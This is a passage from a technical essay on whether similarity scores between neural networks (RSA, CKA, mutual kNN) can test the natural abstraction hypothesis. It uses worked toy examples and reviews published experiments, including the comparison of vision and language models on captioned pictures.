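# What similarity scores between neural networks show about the natural abstraction hypothesis

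## The hypothesis, the scores and three kinds of agreement

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds end up with the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It holds that most physical systems have summaries that are far smaller than the systems but still contain whatever matters for predicting events far away, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries. On this view, people have concepts like "tree" and "temperature" because of how trees and gases behave, and a learner with a quite different design that studied the same world would arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis because human values concern trees, cars and other people rather than quantum states, so a machine needs concepts that correspond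 to human ones to act on those values.

Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim, and wrote in 2021 that the tools to test it did not yet exist. Machine-learning researchers, though, had been collecting similarity scores, which look like a test of it. An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of simple numerical units. To compute a score, researchers might show the same thousand pictures to two separately trained networks, record the values of the units, and use a formula to reduce the two recordings to one number for how alike they are. The score is often high. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite the results of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as a sign that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations".

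Drawing a conclusion about the natural abstraction hypothesis from a similarity score takes more steps than it seems to, because the hypothesis is about information in the environment, while the score is based on distances inside the networks.

### What a patch of a gear gives away

A spinning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, and almost all the detail of their positions and velocities is useless for predicting the rest of the gearbox. The rotation speed is useful, and you can get it from any small patch of the metal by dividing the average velocity of the patch's atoms by its distance from the axle. A patch 2 cm out that moves at 10 cm per second gives 5 radians per second, and so does a patch 4 cm out that moves at 20 cm per second. You can't get the rotation speed from a single atom's velocity, because an iron atom at room temperature jitters at hundreds of metres per second,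 far faster than the gear moves. Measuring a distant patch wouldn't tell you anything about that atom's jitter.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, use this example to separate two claims that people often conflate. Their Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their Redundant Information Hypothesis describes natural abstractions mathematically, as functions of redundant information. Information is redundant if, like the gear's speed, it can be recovered from any one of several separate parts of the environment.

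Either claim could be true without the other. Networks might all learn the same summaries for reasons unrelated to redundancy, perhaps because they share an architecture or training data. Or redundancy might identify a good list of variables that most networks don't learn. A similarity score is direct evidence only about the first claim, because its calculation doesn't refer to parts of the environment.

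The second claim would be trivial if nearly all information were redundant, so Chan and colleagues include in it the condition that most information is not redundant. They give Wentworth's reasons: physical interactions are local, each step of transmission adds noise, and chaos amplifies small uncertainties. Wentworth's example is a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls. Over time, any uncertainty about the balls' starting positions grows until only the conserved quantities are predictable (the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box).

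Two networks may also both contain redundant information about the gear but represent different features of it. The gear's speed and temperature are equally easy to read from any patch, and so is any mixture of the two, such as three times the speed plus half the temperature. One network may have speed and temperature separately while the other has only a blend. Chan and colleagues say that every natural abstraction is supposed to be a function of redundant information, but that many functions of redundant information are not natural abstractions. The hypothesis therefore needs an extra premise, that the summaries learners use form a roughly discrete set (speed, temperature) instead of a smooth continuum of blends. Chan and colleagues judged in 2023 that the evidence on whether networks learn the same features was mixed. They cited cases of neurons that match across networks, and a study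 of networks trained on group composition (an algebra task) that learned different representations despite having the same architecture and seeing the data in the same order.

### Redundancy and mediation in symbols

Write $X_1, \dots, X_n$ for the observed parts of the environment and $\Lambda$ for a candidate summary. Wentworth and Lorell state two conditions. The redundancy condition is

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every part } X_i,$$

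where $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after someone has looked at $X_i$ alone. If a gear has eight equally likely speeds, an observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. One patch of metal brings that down to about zero, whichever patch it is. One atom leaves it at nearly 3. The small number $\varepsilon$ sets how much leftover uncertainty to tolerate, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ each part fixes $\Lambda$ completely.

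The mediation condition requires the parts to be independent of one another given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

$\Lambda$ must then account for anything that two parts have in common. For the approximate version, Wentworth and Lorell allow a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) of at most $\varepsilon$ between the true distribution and the one that treats the parts as independent given $\Lambda$.

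Neither condition implies the other. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because the rolls are independent given the bias, but it is not redundant, because a single roll reveals very little about it. A bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, but it need not mediate between them, because the patches may also have the lighting in common. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and the molecular details of separate chunks are independent given that temperature. If gears vary in temperature, a gear's rotation speed alone does not mediate between its patches, because two patches still share information about temperature once the speed is known. Speed and temperature together come much closer to mediating.

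Natural latents don't always exist, and whether one exists depends on how you divide the environment into parts, so calling a variable redundant requires naming the parts. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the parts are single flips, no flip determines much about the others. But with two batches of a thousand flips as the parts, you can nearly always compute the median of the first batch from the second, unless the bias is close to one half.

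When natural latents exist, they are unique in the sense that any two over the same parts determine each other (approximately, if the conditions hold approximately). This follows from Wentworth and Lorell's proof that any mediator determines any redundant variable. They build on this to prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts.

All of these conditions describe a joint probability distribution over $\Lambda$ and the parts of the environment. They don't involve network units, layers or distances, and they don't depend on how the variable is encoded. Temperature has the same conditional entropies whether it is written in Celsius, in Fahrenheit or in a scrambled code that can be looked up in a code book, so if one of these versions is a natural latent, they all are.

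### What the scores compute

The scores start from a stimulus set, a fixed list of $n$ inputs. A network layer with $p$ units turns each input into a vector of $p$ activations, which is that layer's representation of the input. The term comes from neuroscience, where *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* uses it for the pattern of activity that a stimulus produces across a brain region. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix $A$ with one row per stimulus. A second network gives a matrix $B$ with the same number of rows but possibly a different number of columns.

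Comparing $A$ and $B$ entry by entry is hopeless, because unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini faced this problem with brains and computer models in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), and they got round it by comparing relations between stimuli. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has two steps. For each network, compute the dissimilarity $d$ between the activation vectors of every pair of stimuli, which gives a table $D$. Then correlate the two tables:

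$$\text{RSA}(A,B) = \text{corr}\big(v(D_A),\, v(D_B)\big),$$

where $v$ lists the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct entries below the diagonal. A cat and a dog may be close together in both networks and both far from a teapot, and RSA will register this however the units are arranged. Researchers can choose the dissimilarity and the kind of correlation, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that the score's invariances depend on that choice. Euclidean distances survive any rotation of the activation space. If $d$ is instead one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, a common option, rotations can change the result.

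The usual score in machine learning is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted to neural networks. In its linear form, after subtracting each column's mean,

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula looks as if it compares units with units, but an identity in the same paper shows that the numerator equals the inner product of two tables, $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of stimuli. CKA is the cosine of the angle between those tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

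Not every direction in the activation space counts equally. Split each representation into principal components, with variances $\lambda_i$ in one network and $\mu_j$ in the other, and let the unit-length vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ record where the stimuli fall along each component. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

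If both networks contain the same component with a tenth of the variance of their largest one, it gets a hundredth of the weight.

Mutual kNN, the score that Huh and colleagues relied on, throws away even more of the geometry. For each stimulus $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, call the two sets $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$, and average the overlap:

$$m_{\text{kNN}}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}.$$

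Neither the order of the neighbours nor anything about stimuli outside the two sets affects the mutual kNN score. With a thousand stimuli and $k=10$, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours. Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They defend the switch by arguing that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates. They also show that CKA becomes mutual kNN if its sum includes only pairs that are near neighbours in both networks and treats all such pairs as equally close. The choice is defensible, but the claim of convergence is tied to it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which generally favours the idea of universal representations, grants that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the metric.

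The older scores are still used. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a 2025 study of human vision, applies the 2008 method to 24 objects, so each table has 276 distinct entries. It compares the tables by rank correlation. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used metrics for comparing neural representations, and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines it with the 2019 formula unchanged.

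The table shows how altering one of the two representations affects each score. RSA's dissimilarities and the search for neighbours both use Euclidean distance. For contrast, the last column shows the effect on the information that the representation contains about some variable.

| Change to one representation | Linear CKA | RSA | Mutual kNN | Information about a variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
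| Reorder the units | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate or reflect the space | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | same | same | same | same |
| Add one fixed vector to every row | same | same | same | same |
| Stretch some directions more than others | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Apply any other one-to-one recoding | can change | can change | can change | same |

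Stretching a representation unevenly destroys no information, but it can change the scores a lot. For example, if a representation has two uncorrelated columns of equal variance and you multiply the second by ten, you can recover the original by dividing that column by ten. But the CKA between the original and the stretched version is 0.71.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to behave this way, but Raghu and colleagues had earlier argued that a score should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer can cancel such a map in its weights and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues answered that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that the large directions tend to match across networks. They also proved that a score with the broader invariance becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, because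 all full-rank representations then get the same value. Their case is good for matching layers between networks. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the argument of Raghu and colleagues is more persuasive, since redundancy depends on what one can recover, regardless of scale. Kornblith and colleagues warn that the quantity underneath CKA, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, "is not an estimator of mutual information".

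### Geometry, information and causal role

Two networks can agree in at least three ways, each requiring different evidence. Geometric agreement means that they arrange the stimuli alike. A similarity score shows this for the stimuli tested if it is well above the scores the same networks get when the pairing of stimuli between them is shuffled. Shared information content means that a named variable can be recovered from both representations. To show this, researchers fit the same specified kind of predictor to each representation and check that both predictors recover the variable on new stimuli. Shared causal role means that the variable plays the same part in both computations. Showing this requires intervention, in which researchers alter the activations that carry the variable and test whether the two networks' outputs shift in the same way.

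The phrase "of the same specified kind" limits the predictor. Without that limit, nearly all networks contain the same information about a finite stimulus set, and the agreement is trivial. This is because if a network gives every stimulus a distinct activation vector, a big enough lookup table can recover any property of those stimuli from the vectors, even when the network's weights are random.

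People have long confused geometry with information. The abstract of *Representational similarity analysis* describes dissimilarity tables as characterising "the information carried by a given representation". This description has some basis, because Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA can be expressed exactly in terms of decoders. A target $z$ is a list of numbers, one per stimulus. For each target, we fit a linear readout from each network, with a penalty on large weights, and take the inner product of the two readouts. Averaging this over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then normalising, gives linear CKA.

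But the average is over arbitrary targets, while the hypothesis is about particular ones. For a single target, such as the rotation speed of the gear in each picture, the agreement between the readouts is proportional to $z^{\top}AA^{\top}BB^{\top}z$, which can be small even when the average is large. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the single-target version may suit comparisons where the researcher already has a hypothesis. It would suit this comparison once someone specifies the variable.

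Geometry is an even weaker guide to causal role. Klabunde and colleagues observe that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations. The only dependable inference is that if two networks' outputs differ, and the final classification layer can't account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. Harvey and colleagues cite a case in which recurrent networks of different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports something like the reverse for language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers before the models commit to an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Randomly initialised models scored higher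 than trained ones, which counts against treating a high score as a sign of learning. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make a serious argument in *Contravariance Theory* that these distinctions matter less than they seem to. They consider two networks whose representations match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) at two adjacent layers. A nonlinearity separates the layers, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero and so puts a kink in each unit's response. An affine map can't erase a kink. If every unit's kink matters for the task, the units must match one to one, up to rescaling, because otherwise the affine match would fail at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for hard tasks and minimal networks, the choice of metric doesn't affect the results much.

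If that held for large trained networks, agreement in geometry would reveal a good deal about how they compute. But those networks are hardly minimal, and the theorem assumes an affine match over all the task's inputs. A CKA score is weak evidence for such a match because it covers only the stimuli in the set. Even an exact affine match does not guarantee a high score, as with the stretched column above.

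### From a high score to redundant information

Written out in full, the inference from similarity scores to the natural abstraction hypothesis needs the following steps, each with evidence of its own.

1. Two networks get a high similarity score on some stimulus set.
2. The score reflects something the networks learned about the stimuli. Untrained networks of the same design would score clearly lower, and so would the trained ones after a shuffle of the stimuli.
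3. The agreement extends to other stimuli from the same environment, including ones that vary in ways the original set did not.
4. Because the arrangements match, the representations share information content: there is a variable $\Lambda$ that predictors of one specified kind can recover from both.
5. $\Lambda$ is redundant in the environment, so that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon$ for every part $X_i$, with the parts named in advance.
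6. Both networks use $\Lambda$, and it has the same causal role in each.
7. Therefore both networks track the same redundant information.

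## A three-variable world worked out by hand

Several of these steps can fail in an environment small enough to check every case by hand. Three fair coins each give +1 or −1, and we call the results $S$, $N_1$ and $N_2$. The environment has two parts, $X_1=(S,N_1)$ and $X_2=(S,N_2)$. $S$ is like the gear's rotation speed, while $N_1$ and $N_2$ are like the jitter of one atom in each of two patches.

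Either part alone determines $S$, so $H(S\mid X_1)=H(S\mid X_2)=0$ and the redundancy condition holds with no error. Given $S$, the only uncertainty left is $N_1$ in $X_1$ and $N_2$ in $X_2$. $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent, so the mediation condition holds as well, and $S$ is an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give a general test for two parts: an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. Here the constraint is that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same first entry.

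$N_1$ fails both conditions. Observing only $X_2$ leaves a full bit of uncertainty about $N_1$, and knowing $N_1$ doesn't account for the $S$ that the two parts share. $N_2$ fails both for the same reasons, with the parts swapped. Each is a detail of only one part, so the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners in this world will converge on $S$ and not on $N_1$ or $N_2$.

### Five pairs of networks

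Suppose that two networks, A and B, both receive $X_1$ and $X_2$ as input, and that the stimulus set contains each of the eight possible states once. The set then covers the whole environment, so collecting more data wouldn't change any of the scores.

Linear CKA is easiest to compute here from covariances. It equals $\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_F^2$ divided by $\lVert\Sigma_A\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_B\rVert_F$, where $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of each network's units and $\Sigma_{AB}$ contains the covariances between A's units and B's. The three variables each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so most of the entries are 0.

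In the first pair, A's representation is $(3N_1, S)$ and B's is $(3N_1, N_2)$. Tripling a unit multiplies its variance by nine, so

$$\Sigma_A=\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{AB}=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $\Sigma_{AB}$ add up to 81. Those of $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ add up to 82 each, so the denominator is $\sqrt{82}\times\sqrt{82}$ and the CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. But B contains no information about $S$, so no predictor could recover $S$ from B more reliably than a coin toss. The networks share $N_1$, so the inference holds through step 4 with $\Lambda=N_1$ and fails at step 5, because $N_1$ is not redundant.

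The second pair reverses the sizes, so A is $(S, 3N_1)$ and B is $(S, 3N_2)$. The denominator is again 82. The only non-zero entry of $\Sigma_{AB}$ is the variance of $S$, which is 1, so the CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. Both networks have a unit for $S$, as the hypothesis predicts, but a researcher looking for high scores would discard this pair at step 1.

If the factor is $c$ instead of 3, the first pair scores $c^4/(c^4+1)$ and the second scores $1/(c^4+1)$. Both scores are 0.5 at $c=1$, but at $c=2$ they are already 0.94 and 0.06.

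In the third pair, A is $(S, N_1)$ and B is $(SN_1, N_1)$. Multiplying B's two units gives $S$, because $N_1^2=1$, and multiplying A's gives $SN_1$. Each representation can therefore be computed from the other, so they contain the same information. But $SN_1$ has zero covariance with both $S$ and $N_1$, so only the $N_1$ units match, and the CKA is $1/(\sqrt2\times\sqrt2)=0.5$. Whether $S$ counts as usable information in B depends on the predictor. A linear regression of $S$ on B's units has coefficients of zero, while a predictor that can multiply two units recovers $S$ perfectly.

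For the fourth pair, let A have the single unit $S$ and B the single unit $N_1$, and keep only the four stimuli in which $N_1$ equals $S$. A and B then produce the same number on every stimulus, so the CKA is 1. A predictor fitted and tested on these stimuli would also appear to recover $S$ from B without error. In the full environment, the covariance between $S$ and $N_1$ is 0, so the CKA is also 0.

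The fifth pair has identical hidden layers, $(S, N_1)$ in both networks, so the CKA is 1 on any stimuli where the units vary. A's output copies the $S$ unit, while B's copies the $N_1$ unit. Reversing the sign of the $S$ unit in both networks therefore changes A's output but not B's.

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Linear CKA | Status of $S$ | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(3N_1, S)$ | $(3N_1, N_2)$ | 81/82 ≈ 0.99 | In A only | 5: the shared variable, $N_1$, is not redundant |
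| 2 | $(S, 3N_1)$ | $(S, 3N_2)$ | 1/82 ≈ 0.01 | In both | 1: the score is low although both contain $S$ |
| 3 | $(S, N_1)$ | $(SN_1, N_1)$ | 0.5 | In both, but B requires a nonlinear predictor | 4: a partial match in geometry, identical information |
| 4 | $S$ | $N_1$ | 1 on the chosen stimuli, 0 on all eight | In A only | 3: the agreement does not extend to other stimuli |
| 5 | $(S, N_1)$, output $S$ | $(S, N_1)$, output $N_1$ | 1 | In both, but only A's output depends on it | 6: the causal roles differ |

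The first pair shows that a high CKA is not sufficient for two networks to share $S$, and the second shows that it is not necessary.

Changing the score doesn't help much. Williams (2025), *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, states that RSA on squared distances agrees exactly with linear CKA if RSA includes CKA's centring step and compares the tables by cosine, so the CKA column also holds for that version of RSA. Without centring, the correlation between the two tables of squared distances is 0.99 for the first pair and −0.20 for the second. Mutual kNN with $k=3$ gives the first pair a score of 1, because in both networks each state's three nearest neighbours are the other three states with the same $N_1$. It gives the second pair 1/3, below the 3/7 that unrelated networks would average with so few stimuli.

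Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, removes the distortion caused by the units' scale. Its usual score, the mean squared canonical correlation, is 0.5 for both the first and second pairs, since one of the two directions matches in each. The score is therefore the same whether the networks share $S$ or a private detail. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing networks on a single target. With $S$ as the target, this distinguishes the two pairs, because the linear readouts of $S$ have no agreement in the first and match perfectly in the second. The third pair still scores zero because the readouts are linear.

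### How far-fetched the numbers are

A counterexample doesn't show how often trained networks resemble it. The first two pairs depend on one variable having nine times the variance of another, and training might never produce such a large difference in variance between variables that matter equally.

Training can produce a gap of about that size. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which in ±1 notation is a product like the $SN_1$ of the third pair. The networks learned both features perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained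 over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The consequences for RSA resemble the first two pairs. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. Two networks can compute the same feature through different intermediate steps, and no linear map turns one set of steps into the other.

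These biases might still favour the natural abstraction hypothesis. A network can read a redundant variable from many places, so redundant variables may tend to be easy to learn and account for a large share of the variance. If so, high scores would usually reflect variables like $S$, and cases like the first pair would be rare. This is a reasonable guess about training, but the score can't confirm it, so someone would have to test it separately.

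Yamins and Nayebi handle the second pair differently. They accept that parts of a representation that are irrelevant to the task can dominate raw RSA and make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different, so they propose removing those parts and comparing the core that the task requires. If the task is to report $S$, this works perfectly on the second pair, because removing $N_1$ and $N_2$ leaves both networks with $S$ alone and raises the CKA to 1. It also resolves the first pair, because network B could not perform that task. But the correction depends on knowing what the task requires. Here that means having already picked out $S$, in which case you could simply test for $S$ in each network.

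### Pushing the scores up and down

Researchers have also deliberately made similarity scores diverge from what the representations contain, in both trained networks and brain recordings. Most of what people know about how CKA and RSA can fail comes from their results from 2021 to 2024.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested similarity scores by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. CKA changed detectably only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes, a score that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, changed detectably after about 85% of the components were gone, when accuracy was down to 70%. This real network had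 the same problem as the first pair, because the small directions contained much of the useful information and CKA gave them almost no weight.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from random noise and adjusted it to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots. Even when the adjusted noise reached a CKA close to 1, a decoder identified which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from the noise than from the recordings.

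Cloos and colleagues also worked out why. If you replace one principal component with noise of the same variance, CKA falls by roughly that component's squared variance divided by the sum of all the squared variances. In the first pair, B is A with $S$ replaced by $N_2$, so CKA falls by 1/82. Normalized Bures similarity, a related score that depends on the variances without squaring them, falls by 1/10. The angular Procrustes score, which they compute from normalized Bures similarity, is 0.71. On the monkey data, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. Angular Procrustes is therefore the more informative score, though 0.71 is still high for a network that contains nothing about $S$.

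CKA can also change while the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered what happens if you copy a representation and move some of the stimuli a distance $c$ in one direction. They proved that as $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_{\text{unmoved}}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

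where $\rho$ is the share of stimuli left in place, $\bar{x}_{\text{unmoved}}$ is their average position, and $d$ is the effective number of dimensions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. Take the representation $(S,N_1)$ and move every stimulus with $S=+1$ further out along the $S$ axis. Then $\rho=1/2$, the middle fraction is also 1/2, and $d=2$, so the limit is 0.71. A threshold at zero still separates the two values of $S$ perfectly. The theorem also covers a single outlier, which can bring the score close to zero by itself if it is far enough away.

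Davari and colleagues then retrained an image classifier to keep its original outputs while the CKA values between its own layers moved towards chosen targets. Its accuracy started at 85.9% and fell to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all its layers, or to 85.4% when they lowered it instead. They could also make the table of layer similarities resemble a carrot or a Christmas tree with little loss of accuracy. In the network with raised similarities, training had moved part of one image class far from everything else, much as in the theorem. These comparisons are between layers of one network, so they are less direct evidence about separately trained networks. Davari and colleagues also say that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications.

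Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built a trained version of the fourth pair. They added one coloured pixel to each training picture, and the pixel's position indicated the picture's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to use only the pixel, and its accuracy without it was near chance. They compared this network with a normal one that ignored the pixel. When similar categories had nearby pixel positions, the RSA score was about as high as between two normal networks. When the positions were unrelated to category similarity, the score was much lower. On pictures without pixels, it was low in every case.

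Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things near one another and faces apart from bodies. The pixel-reading network then matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Ordinary photographs don't contain such pixels, but their colour, texture and shape could all follow the same hierarchy, so a similar confound is realistic. The experiments don't establish that it explains any particular published score.

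More recent work comes closer to measuring the causal role of individual units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and in half of them added a training penalty that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Across 20 training runs of each kind, the average CKA was 0.976 for both the ordinary and the specialised networks, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. But the units were organised very differently, and gradient-based estimates of which units contributed to which answers also differed. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks got 31.8% right and the specialised ones 28.2%. That gap is modest, and gradients are weaker evidence of a unit's contribution than intervening on the unit would be. Still, these differences make it hard to maintain that CKA captured how the networks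 compute.

*The Geometry of Updates* proves a result related to the fifth pair, but about learning instead of output. Two tasks can have identical representations even though training would change the output layer in completely unrelated (orthogonal) directions. No score computed from the representations alone can distinguish this case from a comparison of a task with itself. The paper also tested this on a language model, using tasks with the same prompts but different label words. When it used the similarity of activations to choose which task would best prepare the model for another, the choice was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the errors at the output was right 66.7% of the time.

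In most of these experiments, the researchers tried to separate the score from something else. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) instead trained models on neural data from different subjects, with an extra objective that rewarded similarity between the subjects' representations. Training raised the CKA within each batch of training data, but as the weight on the objective rose from 0 to 30, the average RSA score on held-out data fell slightly, from 0.153 to 0.135.

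## Image and text models compared on 1,024 captioned pictures

Both networks in the three-coin world received both parts of the environment, so the first pair could score 0.99 by sharing $N_1$, a detail of $X_1$ alone. If A had received only $X_1$ and B only $X_2$, B could not have contained $N_1$, and any similarity between them would have had to come from $S$. In 2024, Huh and colleagues ran an experiment with roughly this design, giving pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The two kinds of model still partly matched in which items they represented as similar.

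"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" presents this result in support of the hypothesis in its title, which holds that networks converge on one shared representation as they become more capable, and that this representation is a statistical model of the events that produce their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects, which correspond here to pictures and sentences. The Platonic hypothesis is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that many learners arrive at the same summaries, but it does not involve redundancy.

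### The 2024 experiment

The comparison used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures from WIT, a public dataset. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in five ways: sorting pictures into the categories of ImageNet (a large labelled collection), reconstructing hidden parts of pictures (MAE), learning from pictures without labels (DINOv2), matching pictures to captions (CLIP), and CLIP followed by extra training on ImageNet. Two later studies with the same protocol count 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model.

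Each model turned each item into one vector per layer. For a vision model, Huh and colleagues used the class token, a slot where transformers of this kind collect information about the whole picture. For a language model, they averaged over the caption's tokens (the word fragments the model reads). They cut off extreme values, scaled every vector to length 1, and computed mutual kNN with $k=10$ for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer. The score for a pair of models was the highest of these numbers, because nobody knows in advance which layers should match. Using the last token alone instead of the average gave no strong signal.

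The scores rose roughly linearly as language models got better at predicting web text, and better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP models scored highest, as expected given their training on captions, and extra training on ImageNet lowered their scores. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on a common-sense test and school mathematics problems.

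The highest score was only 0.16, which means that, on average, the two models agreed on 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated representations would agree on about 0.1 of the ten. Huh and colleagues ask whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences, and they leave the question open.

Wentworth and Lorell cite this experiment as evidence that networks converge on common concepts. It is closer to a test of redundancy. If the picture is $X_1$ and the caption is $X_2$, a redundant variable is one you can recover from either alone. The experiment doesn't test their translation theorem, which is about two agents who make the same predictions about the same observables, because one of these models deals only with pictures and the other only with text.

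### Why two views test more than one

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other on 1,000 photographs. The models that could solve more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to each other. But two models given the same photograph can both represent anything in it, including details that can't be recovered from any other source, such as the grain of the camera sensor or the exact colour of a pixel in the corner.

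Separate views remove most of this freedom. Let $A=f(X_1)$ be the vision model's representation and $B=g(X_2)$ the language model's. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that computing something from a signal can't add information about a second signal. Applied once to each network, it gives

$$I(A;B)\le I(X_1;X_2),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensor grain does not affect the caption, so it can't contribute to $I(A;B)$. The inequality holds even for CLIP, because a trained CLIP vision model computes its representation from the picture alone, although captions influenced its weights.

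Huh and colleagues' own mathematical argument for convergence avoids this limit by assumption. They imagine a world of discrete events, and learners that train by distinguishing observations that occur close together in time from observations at random times. With enough data, such a learner can end up with vectors whose inner products equal, up to a constant,

$$K(z_a,z_b)=\log\frac{P(z_a,z_b)}{P(z_a)\,P(z_b)}.$$

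This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is high when two events occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the learner trained on pictures and the learner trained on sentences are given the same probabilities. They therefore learn the same table of inner products, and the CKA between them is 1.

In such a world, though, the picture and the sentence each determine the whole event. All information is redundant between the two views, the trivial case that Chan and colleagues exclude from their version of the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues accept that real views lose information. Their examples are a total solar eclipse, which is hard to convey in words, and a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to convey in a picture. They suggest that alignment for such views can rise only to a level set by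 the models' capacity and the mutual information between the views.

### Bits that agree 90% of the time

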